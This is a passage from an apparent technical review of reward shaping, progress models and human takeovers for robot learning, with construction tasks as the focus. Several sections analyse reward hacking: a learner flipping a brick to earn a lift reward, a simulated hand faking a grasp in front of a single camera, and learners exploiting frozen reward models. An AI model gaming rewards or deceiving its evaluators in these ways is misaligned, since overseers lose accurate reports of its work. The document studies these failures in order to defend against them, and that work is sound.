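GPT-4o mini keeps labelling new attempts during training, and the program refits the reward model to the most recent labels. The prompt also encourages GPT-4o mini to change its criteria as the robot improves. For a walking robot, it might first favour standing over lying down and later judge the quality of the steps.

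Jian and colleagues assumed that 15% of the labels were random, while Christiano and colleagues assumed 10%. This assumption helps with occasional mistakes but not with consistent ones. If a language model always preferred taller towers to more stable ones, more labels would only strengthen the error.

LAPP did well on three tasks with a pair of simulated robot hands. The table compares it with the human-designed reward alone and with Eureka:

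| Task | Human-designed reward | Eureka | LAPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour from a kettle | 92% | 93% | 99% |
| Pass a ball | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Turn a cup | 96% | 99% | 99% |

A full training run cost about $2.50 to $3 in language model fees. The system also taught a simulated four-legged robot to do a complete backflip. The robot rotated only 49° on average with the human-designed reward alone, and 53° with Eureka. It rotated only 40° when the reward model used labels from the whole training run instead of recent ones. As in the earlier Atari experiments, the judge had to keep assessing new behaviour.

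LAPP always added its predictions to a human-designed reward, so these results don't show that a language model can do without one. For the backflip, people also trained the robot to jump first, started attempts in mid-air and made the robot lighter during training. None of the tasks involved building.

### How progress models get their labels

A progress model gives a score of 0 at the start of a task and 1 at the end. To train one, developers need videos with a progress label for every frame.

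The simplest progress label is elapsed time. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled each frame of a successful video with the fraction of the video elapsed, so frame 60 of 100 was labelled 0.6. They also paired videos with the wrong instructions and labelled every frame 0.

A model trained only on successful videos may learn that progress always goes up. To prevent this, ReWiND runs part of a video backwards and lowers the progress labels as it reverses. For example, if the video reverses after a robot grasps a cup, the robot appears to drop the cup. ReWiND also doesn't give the model each frame's position in the video, because the model could then predict progress just by counting frames.

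Time is a poor guide when some people take longer than others. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, found that the same fully flattened T-shirt could get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. They had people mark where each subtask began and ended, then calculated the average share of time, ᾱ, that each subtask took. A frame in subtask k gets the label

y = ᾱ₁ + … + ᾱₖ₋₁ + ᾱₖτ

where τ rises from 0 to 1 during the subtask. Suppose placing a block consists of grasping, aligning and releasing, with average shares of 20%, 50% and 30%. A frame halfway through aligning gets 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.45, even if the robot in that video spent unusually long on it. SARM uses one network to identify the subtask and another to estimate τ.

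*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses stages marked by people, but gives each stage about the same share of the total progress. Its model compares two moments instead of scoring one. The label for a step forward is the share of the remaining work that the robot completed, and the label for a step back is the share of the finished work that it lost, as a negative number. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 11%, going from 0.8 to 0.9 as 50%, and falling from 0.8 to 0.6 as −25%. These labels make small improvements near the end easier to detect, which helps when a part must fit into a slot.

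Robo-Dopamine estimates progress by averaging three calculations. One adds up the changes so far, another compares the current scene with the starting scene, and the third compares it with images of the finished task. In a building task, those images would serve as a simple blueprint. The model was trained on about 3,400 hours of robot and human video, and needs one human demonstration to adapt to a new task.

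Marking stages by hand takes time, and SARM needs new annotations and retraining for each task. *SARM2* (2026) replaces its task-specific stages with 21 types of action, found in 200 hours of video covering 100 tasks. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) uses a vision-language model to divide tasks into subtasks. Action types alone wouldn't be enough to measure progress on a tower, since placing the second block and placing the ninth are the same type of action.

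A high score also doesn't prove that the robot completed all the earlier steps, as *RoboLongR* (2026) points out. Its reward model is therefore trained on the order of the stages and keeps a memory of the attempt so far. In an arch, for example, a later block may hide a badly placed one that will bring the structure down.

### Turning the score into a reward

ReWiND gives the learner its progress score at every step, plus a bonus for success. This isn't potential-based shaping, so a robot could keep collecting reward by holding a block just short of its place, as with the Lego reward. The success bonus must exceed the progress rewards the robot gives up by finishing.

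Chen and colleagues mainly used SARM's scores to choose what a robot should imitate. Their program measures how much progress each short section of a demonstration makes. Sections that gain a lot get full weight, those that gain a little usually get less, and those that lose progress get none. The robot can't collect extra reward by waiting, because the scores only affect how much it learns from each recorded section.

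Robo-Dopamine uses potential-based reward shaping, with its progress estimate as the potential. Tan and colleagues contrast this with rewarding only increases in progress, which gives the robot no separate reward for finishing and can make it avoid a risky last step. On three real tasks, average success fell from 85.0% to 41.3% without the potential-based reward, because the robots reached nearly finished states and stayed there.

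However, Robo-Dopamine's task reward also comes from the progress model. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the model's progress estimate reaches 0.95, so it can train without a person watching. If the model scores a crooked block at 0.96, the robot is rewarded for the mistake, and potential-based shaping doesn't correct this because it preserves the best policy for whatever task reward it is given. The proof also covers only attempts that never end, so in real attempts the potential must be zero at the end.

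Zhang and colleagues decided against a fixed threshold because the range of scores varied between unfamiliar tasks. In their experiments on real robots, a person reported each success instead.

### Insertion, assembly and other robot tasks

Tan and colleagues tested Robo-Dopamine on eight real-world tasks, including insertion, completing an electrical circuit and assembly. Its average success rate was 95.2%, compared with 68.0% for reinforcement learning with a sparse reward and 9.8% for imitation learning from 50 demonstrations. Training on each task took about 150 attempts, or an hour of robot time.

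With Robo-Dopamine, the robot inserted a square part in 19 of 20 trials and completed the circuit in all 20. With imitation alone, it succeeded in 7 insertion trials and 5 circuit trials. Robo-Dopamine's insertion successes dropped to 15 when the researchers changed the object or the layout. The imitation results for these two tasks and a third, capping a pen, are too high for an average of 9.8% over all eight tasks, so that average probably comes from separate trials.

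The training method may explain part of the gap between 95.2% and 68.0%. The sparse-reward robots were trained with ConRFT, while Tan and colleagues paired their progress reward with Cal-QL. In ten simulated tasks, the final success rates were almost the same, at 81.0% with the progress reward and 79.9% with the sparse one. Learning was faster with the progress reward, taking 395 attempts to reach 80% of the final success rate, compared with 560 with the sparse reward.

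ReWiND helped more in simulation, where sparse rewards gave almost no success on eight unfamiliar tasks. It reached 79%, compared with about 40% for the next-best reward model. These averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised average success from 12% to 68% over five tasks, including folding a towel and putting a cup on a plate. People still supplied demonstrations of the training tasks, reset the scene after each attempt and signalled success.

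SARM's main test was folding T-shirts, a task that, like assembly, has several stages but involves soft material. With SARM, the robot succeeded in 10 of 12 trials when the shirt started flat and 8 of 12 when it started crumpled. A policy that imitated all the demonstrations equally succeeded once with flat shirts and never with crumpled ones. When Chen and colleagues used a ReWiND model instead of SARM to choose which sections to imitate, the robot succeeded six times with flat shirts and three times with crumpled ones. The trials were few, but they suggest that better progress estimates also led to better policies.

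### Near misses and other errors

Tan and colleagues tested several models on 60 recorded attempts to stack blocks. A third of the attempts succeeded, a third partly succeeded and a third failed, so a model guessing at random would get about 20 right.

| Model | Correct out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine, several cameras | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 51 |
| Robo-Dopamine, one camera | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 |
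| Qwen3-VL | 43 |
| GVL | 25 |
| VLAC | 19 |

The general-purpose models often classed near misses as successes. GVL and VLAC, two earlier progress models, performed close to chance, mainly because they lost track of a block when the robot's hand covered it. Extra cameras helped Robo-Dopamine with the same problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

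Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in which models classified 36 attempts to fold a T-shirt as successes, partial successes or failures. SARM classified 35 correctly and ReWiND 27. ReWiND recognized all 12 successes but only 7 of the 12 failures. Another model, VLC, classified all the successes correctly and all the other attempts incorrectly. When SARM was trained without rewound videos, its score fell to 30 because it also became overly optimistic. On unloading dishes, SARM led ReWiND by only 30 to 28. The test was slightly easier than it looks, because the researchers set the boundary between partial success and failure so that half of the unsuccessful attempts fell on each side.

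The order of the scores can matter more to a learner than the labels. Zhang and colleagues measured how well ReWiND ranked failures, near successes and successes on 17 unfamiliar tasks. It scored 0.82 with rewound videos and 0.56 without them, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Many studies instead test whether a model can put the frames of a successful video in order, which provides little evidence of how it scores mistakes.

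Progress models can also score good work too low. ReWiND gave too low a score to a successful demonstration in which a robot passed a sponge from one arm to the other and scrubbed a plate. The researchers suspect that the sponge was hard to see and that the model's outside training data had no examples of two-armed robots. Without a demonstration of the new task, Robo-Dopamine sometimes penalized good actions and rewarded bad ones, which lowered average success on three real tasks from 85.0% to 63.2%.

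To limit such errors, Tan and colleagues proposed an optional check that compares the estimate based on the starting images with the one based on the goal images. When the two disagree, the program mostly keeps its previous progress score. The check can't catch an error that affects both estimates, as when a crooked block looks straight from every camera.

Two arches may look almost identical even though only one will stand, so camera images may not be enough to tell them apart. A program that calculates the forces between blocks, like the one Wang and colleagues use to rule out unstable placements, could distinguish them more directly.

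## How shaped rewards are exploited or mislead the learner

A camera-based reward model may give the same reward to an arch that will stand and to one that is about to fall, so the reward doesn't train the learner to favor the sound one. Hand-written formulas and human trainers can fail similarly by rewarding something that usually accompanies good work rather than the good work itself.

Shaped rewards can fail through exploitation, where the learner earns a high reward without finishing the task, or through misdirection, where following the reward leads it away from a finished structure. A designer can tell them apart by comparing the return for finishing the task with the return for what the learner actually does. If finishing earns less, the problem is exploitation, and a better learning algorithm will make it worse. A misdirected learner is stuck even though finishing would earn more,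 and more exploration may be enough to fix the problem.

By this test, the bicycle that rode in circles and the positive circuits in Knox and Stone's maze were cases of exploitation. The Lego learner kept its grasping reward instead of stacking the bricks. If the rewards were the same as in the final version, it gave up 1 per step to keep 0.25, so the reward misled it rather than being exploited.

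### A measurement that stands in for the goal

In a well-known case of exploitation from the same Lego study, Popov and colleagues wanted to reward the simulated arm for grasping a brick and used the brick's height as evidence of a grasp. In one early version, the learner turned the brick over and collected the reward without grasping it properly.

The original paper says only that the program calculated the reward "with the wrong reference point on the brick". Later accounts often say that it measured the height of the brick's underside, which would explain the result. The underside is level with the table when the brick lies normally, but one brick's height above the table when the brick is upside down. If that height counts as a lift, flipping the brick earns the same reward as grasping it and is much easier to learn.

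Height was a reasonable measure of the behaviour the designers wanted, since an arm that grasps a brick and raises it also raises every point on it. But flipping the brick can raise the measured point without lifting the whole brick. The reward rises as the learner gets better at flipping, so someone has to watch the robot, not just a graph of the reward, to notice the problem. The published reward has a simple fix, which is to count only lifts of at least 3 cm, more than a flip can produce.

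### A judge who sees one camera angle

People can also reward behavior that only looks successful. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of its work with Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that learned from people's comparisons of video clips. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to stop in front of the object so that it only appeared on camera to be grasping it.

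The same mistake could occur even if the judges were careful and the reward model fitted their answers perfectly. Suppose a real grasp and a false one look identical on screen. The judges prefer either one to a miss and rate the two as equal, so the model gives both the same reward. The learner will probably find the false grasp first, because it only requires the hand to be somewhere on the line between the camera and the object, while a real grasp requires precise contact. After that, switching to a real grasp earns the learner no extra reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a blog post about human feedback, attributes the problem to the single camera angle, from which the evaluator cannot distinguish the two.

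More comparisons from the same angle would only repeat a consistent mistake, so the judges need better evidence. OpenAI added thick white lines to make depth easier to judge and reports that this dealt with the problem, but gives no measurements. Extra cameras similarly helped Robo-Dopamine judge stacking attempts. In a building task, the robot could also let go of each block and move its arm out of view before the clip ends, so the judge sees whether the block stays up.

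### A reward model pushed beyond its data

A reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that no judge has seen. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this matters by comparing a reward model updated with continuing feedback to one that was frozen.

The learner first imitated recordings of an expert player. It then trained on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. The comparisons were collected throughout training, and in most runs a program made them by preferring the clip with more points in the game. The learner never received the score.

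The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run in each of nine games and used it to train a new learner. The new learner did not do significantly better than learners with continuing feedback in any of the games, even though having a complete reward model from the start should have made learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, it did much worse, and the model's predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed.

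The frozen reward model failed with a new learner, although it had already trained one successfully. During the original run, the model had to be accurate mainly for situations that the first learner reached. When that learner drifted towards something the model scored too highly, the next human comparisons corrected the model. A new learner takes a different path and can reach situations that people never compared.

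Reinforcement learning also tends to find the structures that a model overrates most. Suppose a model rates 1,000 kinds of unfinished structure that should all be rated 0, and its errors are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the 1,000 ratings will then be close to 1 on average, which is the correct rating for a finished tower. A learner that searches for the highest rating may therefore settle on an unfinished structure, even though the model is right on average.

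Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when feedback stopped. With continuing feedback, scores sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the judge's answers contained errors, but then recovered. On a real robot, even a temporary failure could break something. The simulated judge read the score directly, so a misleading camera angle couldn't affect its answers. The experiment therefore shows that continuing feedback can correct the reward model's errors, but it doesn't show that more feedback would correct errors made by the judge.

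These results also suggest caution about training on a substitute after the trainer has left, as GUIDE does for its last ten minutes. GUIDE has some protection because it adds the substitute's ratings to a task reward.

The 2025 experiments with Robo-Dopamine showed that robots can exploit progress models and also be misdirected by them. Without the potential-based reward, the robots exploited the model by lingering in nearly finished states. The model also sometimes misdirected them when there was no demonstration of the new task.

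### A bridge that must go up before it goes across

In the bridge simulator, the reward for narrowing the gap can mislead the learner when the blocks are slippery. El Amrani trained learners with a friction coefficient of 0.7 and, citing the 2023 study by Vallat and colleagues, explains that at 0.5 the robots must first build small vertical towers at the supports to increase the friction there before building across. Without the towers, the structure slips off its supports and collapses. Lower friction requires taller towers.

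Vallat's weights give this order lower rewards at first. A tower block that touches one face and doesn't narrow the gap earns 0.05 − 0.2, or −0.15. A block that reaches out over the gap earns a further 0.4, for a total of 0.25. A learner that compares only these immediate rewards will always choose the block that reaches out.

Suppose it does so, and the third block makes the structure slip. If that block earns no bonuses, the return is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.81 × 2.2, or about −1.3. Now suppose it places one tower block at each support and then completes the bridge with six blocks that each narrow the gap. The return is about 3.1. Finishing still gives a far higher return, so the reward isn't exploitable in this example. But a learner that has never finished a bridge has never received the 3.1. The penalty for the collapse also comes right after the third block, although the real mistake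 was leaving out the towers.

In El Amrani's high-friction tests, the bonus for narrowing the gap seemed to encourage placing a useless block on top of a bridge. El Amrani doesn't test whether the bonus also causes the difficulty at low friction. Making the bonus potential-based would leave the best policy unchanged, but the early rewards would still favour reaching across the gap. Gradually removing the bonus would eliminate this bias later in training, but the learner would still have to find the towers by exploring.

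Different weights wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the six features describe a block the same way whether it belongs to a necessary tower or a useless pile. The designer would need another feature, such as the height of the towers up to some limit, or a model that evaluates the whole structure. El Amrani suggests training a neural-network reward with help from human experts. Experts would be needed because people find it hard to judge friction and stability in simulated blocks. Someone who didn't know about the towers would probably prefer the attempt that reached further across.

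People's hints about exploration also misdirected learners in the Atari experiments. Ibarz and colleagues' human judge preferred clips in which the learner seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These preferences created what they call "reward pits", where the learner repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring further. Human feedback was clearly worse than simulated feedback in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*, and better only in *Beamrider*.

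In the racing game *Enduro*, by contrast, the people giving feedback in Christiano and colleagues' experiments helped the learner by rewarding progress towards overtaking. Whether such a hint helps may depend on whether it requires the same behaviour as the goal. A car that keeps closing in on the one ahead will eventually pass it, but a character in *Montezuma's Revenge* can repeatedly walk towards a key and turn back without ever picking it up. If repeating the approach earns more than taking the key, the learner is exploiting the reward rather than just being misled by it.

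### When a reward can be hacked at all

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition. The true reward expresses what the designers want, and the proxy is the reward that the learner trains on. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

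J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. The four-block tower with a bonus of 0.5 for each placement meets this definition. Finishing returns 0.729 under the task reward and looping returns 0, but with the bonuses looping returns 2.63 and finishing returns 2.45.

The researchers illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. The robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, because in this example a proxy can safely omit rooms if together they are worth no more than any single room it includes.

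The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, has an expected value of 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a value of 1 under the owner's reward and 0 under the proxy, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. If the learner can use any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that the expected return is a weighted sum:

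J(π) = Σ R(s, a)F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. The simplest version of the proof lets the learner toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. Suppose a third policy earns as much true reward as a coin with a 40% chance of choosing the best policy, but as much proxy reward as a coin with a 60% chance. A 50% coin then earns more true reward than the third policy but less proxy reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if the two percentages are equal for every policy, which means that the rewards rank all policies the same way.

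Potential-based shaping passes this strict test because it shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. Most other shaping rewards fail it, and restricting the policies to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic ones doesn't help. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some nontrivial proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward and still can't be hacked.

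The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It also doesn't cover how likely a learner is to find the harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if the only disagreement involves an excellent policy that the learner would probably never find because its proxy reward is low. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a deliberately imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. A hackable reward can therefore still be useful, but the designers have to limit how the learner uses it or check the resulting policy.

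### Matching defences to failures

The main defences work against different failures, and each depends on something that a building project may not have:

| Defence | Failure it can address | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the policy by the task reward alone | Exploitation of a shaping reward | A reliable test of the finished work |
| Continuing feedback | Errors in a reward model | A judge who can see what is wrong |
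| Several reward models | Random errors in a reward model | Models that make different mistakes |
| Limits on policy change | Exploitation through unfamiliar behaviour | A starting policy that sometimes succeeds |
| Correcting the reward | Visible flaws in a hand-written reward | Someone who recognizes the bad behaviour |

Evaluating the policy by the task reward detects a failure but doesn't prevent it. Bahrpeyma's definition of reward shaping already includes this evaluation. In the Atari experiments with frozen models, the collapse showed only in the game's score. Skalse and colleagues note that the true reward often rises at first and then drops suddenly. Designers can therefore save the policy at regular intervals and keep the version that completes the most structures.

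This check is harder when success is rare. A policy that finishes 1% of its towers has a 37% chance of finishing none in 100 test attempts, so it may look no better than a policy that never succeeds. The check also doesn't reveal faults in the task reward itself, and it can't be used for the village house in Minecraft, which has no task reward.

Developers can average the predictions of several reward models, or distrust the predictions where they differ. In the example with 1,000 unfinished structures, averaging five models with independent errors would reduce the highest rating from about 1 to about 0.4. However, real models often share errors because they learn from the same judgements. If every clip shows the false grasp from the same angle, all the models will reward it.

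There is little direct evidence for this defence in building tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that selecting clips by disagreement worked no better than selecting them at random, and it slowed updates to the reward model. El Amrani saw little benefit from using three models and proposes trying ten. Both studies used disagreement to decide what to ask the judge, so they don't show whether it could stop a learner from exploiting a doubtful reward. FRESH did ignore uncertain predictions, but it worked best with a threshold that rejected few of them.

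### Limiting how far the policy can move

Designers usually choose a reward that works for the behaviour they expect. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a base policy, such as an existing controller, and requires the proxy reward to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy that gets less true reward than the base policy.

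One example is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally, but the learner learned to raise the average by blocking the ramps onto a motorway. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars on the ramps stopped altogether.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ (1/r)[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

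Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the states it visits and the actions it takes there. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has improved by 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward has improved by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy. Subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward therefore discourages changes that raise the proxy reward too little for how far they move the policy from the base.

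In earlier work, researchers usually limited how much a policy's choice of action could change in each state. The theorem also limits how much the states the policy reaches can change. This matters in long tasks because small changes accumulate. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time led to dangerous blood sugar levels. If a robot tilts every block by one extra degree, each placement barely changes, but the arch may end up far from its planned position.

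The table gives the median true reward over five runs in two of the simulated tasks. Higher numbers, meaning those closer to zero, are better:

| Training | Blood sugar control (thousands) | Pandemic restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy without a limit | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, limit on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| Proxy, limit on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 |
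| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Both limits prevented most of the damage, but only the limit on states and actions improved on the base policy. In the pandemic task, the improvement was small compared with what the true reward made possible. The table shows each method at its best penalty strength. The strength given by the theorem depends on r, which designers must estimate if they don't know the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition with robust optimization, which seeks the best worst-case result.

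The theorem is hard to apply to a building task with a sparse reward. If the base policy never finishes a tower, its task reward is always zero and can't correlate with any other reward. The theorem also covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits, and those would include no finished tower. A limit on policy change is therefore better suited to improving a robot that already builds some towers than to finding the first success.

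### Correcting the reward itself

People often recognize bad behaviour more easily than they can write a reward that prevents it. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, turned this into a method called ITERS. It repeats four steps:

1. The learner trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, and the program shows the person its ten best attempts according to the current reward.
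2. The person marks a short stretch of unwanted behaviour and explains the objection by pointing to a feature of the situation, pointing to the actions, or writing a simple rule.
3. The program generates 10,000 variations of the marked stretch. It preserves whatever the explanation mentions and randomizes the rest.
4. A neural network learns from these examples to predict how often the person has marked similar behaviour. The program uses its prediction as a penalty in the next round, so repeated complaints have a stronger effect.

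If a robot kept removing and replacing a block, a person could mark those two actions as the reason for their negative feedback. The program would then generate examples of the same loop with different blocks in place, so the person wouldn't have to flag it at every stage of building the tower.

The researchers tested ITERS on three tasks with a deliberately flawed reward. In a small grid, the learner lost 1 for every step forward but nothing for turning, and earned 1 at the goal. Without discounting, reaching a goal four steps away would earn −3, so the learner scored higher by turning on the spot. With an average of three marked stretches over 50 rounds, it matched a learner trained on the correct reward. In a stock-ordering task, ITERS needed about four marked stretches to discourage too many deliveries. In a driving simulator, it needed about 123 to prevent frequent lane changes, because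 the learner could change lanes in many situations.

A program gave all the feedback by applying a fixed rule, so the experiments don't show how well ITERS handles forgetful or inconsistent people. Gajcin and colleagues also had to find the penalty's weight by trial and error. In the grid, 0.2 worked less well than 0.1, perhaps because it penalized good actions too. The marked stretches were at most seven steps long, so a person couldn't mark a bad placement together with a collapse ten blocks later. ITERS also only adds penalties, so on the slippery bridge it could discourage the robots from reaching out too early but couldn't reward them for building the towers.

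A correction can also come from comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward and add a learned correction, g:

new reward = hand-written reward + g

The judge compares attempts by the current policy with attempts by a reference policy, such as a simple controller. The program fits g to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula but keeps it close to zero wherever the original reward ranks the attempts correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the program tends to lower the reward for the rejected attempt rather than raise it for the preferred one, because the researchers think most exploited rewards are too high.

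In the four-block example, the judge would prefer a finished tower to an endless loop. Both attempts include placing the first block, but only the loop includes removing it, so the correction would apply mainly to removals. After discounting, a correction of about −0.56 per removal would cancel the bonus of 0.5 for putting the block back.

On reward-hacking tests, this method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward entirely from comparisons, and needed far fewer comparisons to produce good policies. A program again judged the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Cao and colleagues, who learned a similar correction for robot manipulation and found that it helped. Cao and colleagues' standard way of fitting the correction did less well on the reward-hacking tests, where the original reward led to much worse behaviour.

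The method can also learn to raise rewards, because the program gradually relaxes its bias toward lowering them. In principle, it could therefore correct the reward for the slippery bridge, but only if the current policy or the reference policy sometimes builds a tower, since the judge cannot prefer a tower that never appears in the attempts.

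## Demonstrations, takeovers and curricula as alternatives

People may get more from their time by helping the learner succeed than by shaping its reward. They can demonstrate the task, take over when an attempt goes wrong, or set up easier versions for practice. For example, if a robot never builds a tower, people comparing its attempts have no success to prefer, but a person can operate the robot to build one. The learner then has an example of success, and the reward can stay at 1 for a standing tower and 0 for anything else.

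In the running example, one demonstration of ten correct placements gives the learner a success that it would reach by guessing only about once in 60 million attempts. The learner can then replay the demonstration to estimate the value of each placement, without anyone scoring a half-built tower. With a learning rate of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the first pass through the ten steps raises the estimate for the last placement to 1, and the second raises the estimate for the ninth to 0.9. After ten passes, the estimate for the first placement reaches 0.39.

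But a demonstration covers only the states the demonstrator passes through. If a policy copies each placement correctly 95% of the time, it finishes the tower in about 60% of attempts. After a mistake, it faces a structure that no demonstration contains. A person who takes over at that point shows it how to recover.

### Takeovers on real robots

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built their HIL-SERL system around takeovers. Training has four parts:

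1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images, and its verdict becomes the task reward.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse for a few steps and then hands back control.
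4. The learning algorithm draws half its training data from a store of demonstrations and half from a store of practice. Corrections go into both.

The operator steps in often at first and less as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that finish the task for the robot, because these make its value estimates too high and training unstable.

The trained policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on every individual task, including fitting computer parts and a car dashboard. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but the timing belt task took six hours. Policies that imitated human demonstrations and corrections succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 seconds for the trained policies.

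Takeovers made a large difference on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the robot inserted a memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled the dashboard. With takeovers and about a tenth as many demonstrations, it always succeeded at both. Without demonstrations or takeovers, it never succeeded.

The task closest to construction was assembling an IKEA shelf, which the robot did in all ten trials, compared with one in ten for imitation. But Luo and colleagues divided the job among three separately trained policies and linked them with scripted movements. Each policy took about 2.5 seconds to fit its panel. Even the longest single task in the study took the trained robot less than 14 seconds, and the researchers are unsure whether the method would work for much longer ones.

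Takeovers are also impractical when the action is too fast for a person to correct. In one task, a robot used a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower without toppling it. The robot learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, and succeeded every time.

Luo and colleagues kept the reward sparse because they consider shaping slow to design, specific to each task and sometimes infeasible. They didn't train a version with a shaped reward, so their results show only that these tasks didn't need one. Leaving the reward alone prevents a clumsy correction from changing which policy earns the most reward. The classifier can still be wrong, so a robot could learn to collect reward for unfinished work that looks complete on camera.

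Some later systems turn takeovers into a shaping reward. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the robot loses λρⁱ on the steps before a takeover, where i is 0 for the nearest step and rises by 1 for each earlier one. If λ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, the penalties for the last three steps, counting back from the takeover, are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. This assumes the operator reacted to something the robot had just done. If an arch began to lean three blocks after the real mistake, the penalty would fall on the wrong block. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid* (2026) instead trains a model to predict takeovers and uses the predicted probability as a warning of risk.

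### Fitting a window with 2 mm to spare

Jin and colleagues applied takeovers to a building task in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*. Their simulated robot had to pick up a window half a metre square and fit it into a wall opening with 2 mm of clearance on each side. A small tilt can jam the window against the frame. An installer frees it by pulling it back a little, pivoting it and trying again.

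The robot receives a reward of 1 when the window is correctly seated, which requires it to be within 2 mm of its target position, aligned with the wall and almost still. Otherwise the reward is 0. One skilled operator recorded 50 demonstrations, and the robot trained on these first. It then practised for 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, without updating its policy, so that later training could use its own experience as well as the demonstrations.

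For the rest of the three hours of online training, the operator watched the same camera views as the policy and took over at signs of an approaching jam, such as a gap closing on one side, a window that had stopped advancing, or repeated failed insertions. The operator also used a few takeovers to show the robot how to recover from awkward positions it would rarely reach by itself.

The policy chooses ten small movements at a time, which cover one second. A 60-second attempt therefore takes 60 decisions instead of 600, which makes credit assignment easier. Choosing movements in groups also lets the policy choose a whole recovery movement at once.

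The table shows success across 100 attempts without human help, with the operator's minutes of control during training in brackets. The window started either on a rack or at a random position on the ground.

| Version | From a rack | From the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 100% (12) | 100% (15) |
| No takeovers | 87% (0) | 76% (0) |
| No practice period before updates | 90% (40) | 89% (28) |
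| One movement at a time | 53% (17) | 56% (35) |
| One movement at a time, no takeovers | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| Demonstrations only, policy then frozen | 85% (0) | 87% (0) |
| HIL-SERL | 92% (20) | 82% (26) |

Takeovers mattered most once the window was touching the frame. Starting from the ground without takeovers, the robot got every window it picked up into the opening but seated only 81% of those. That version also did worse than the frozen policy, 76% compared with 87%, so three hours of unsupervised practice may have made performance worse. Each version had only one training session, so the difference could be due to chance.

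The human effort was greater than the 12 and 15 minutes, which count only time at the controls. At half a minute each, the 50 demonstrations would take another 25 minutes, and the operator also had to watch for jams. With the window on a rack, the robot needed hardly any help after the first half hour. An operator might be able to leave then, but the study didn't test this.

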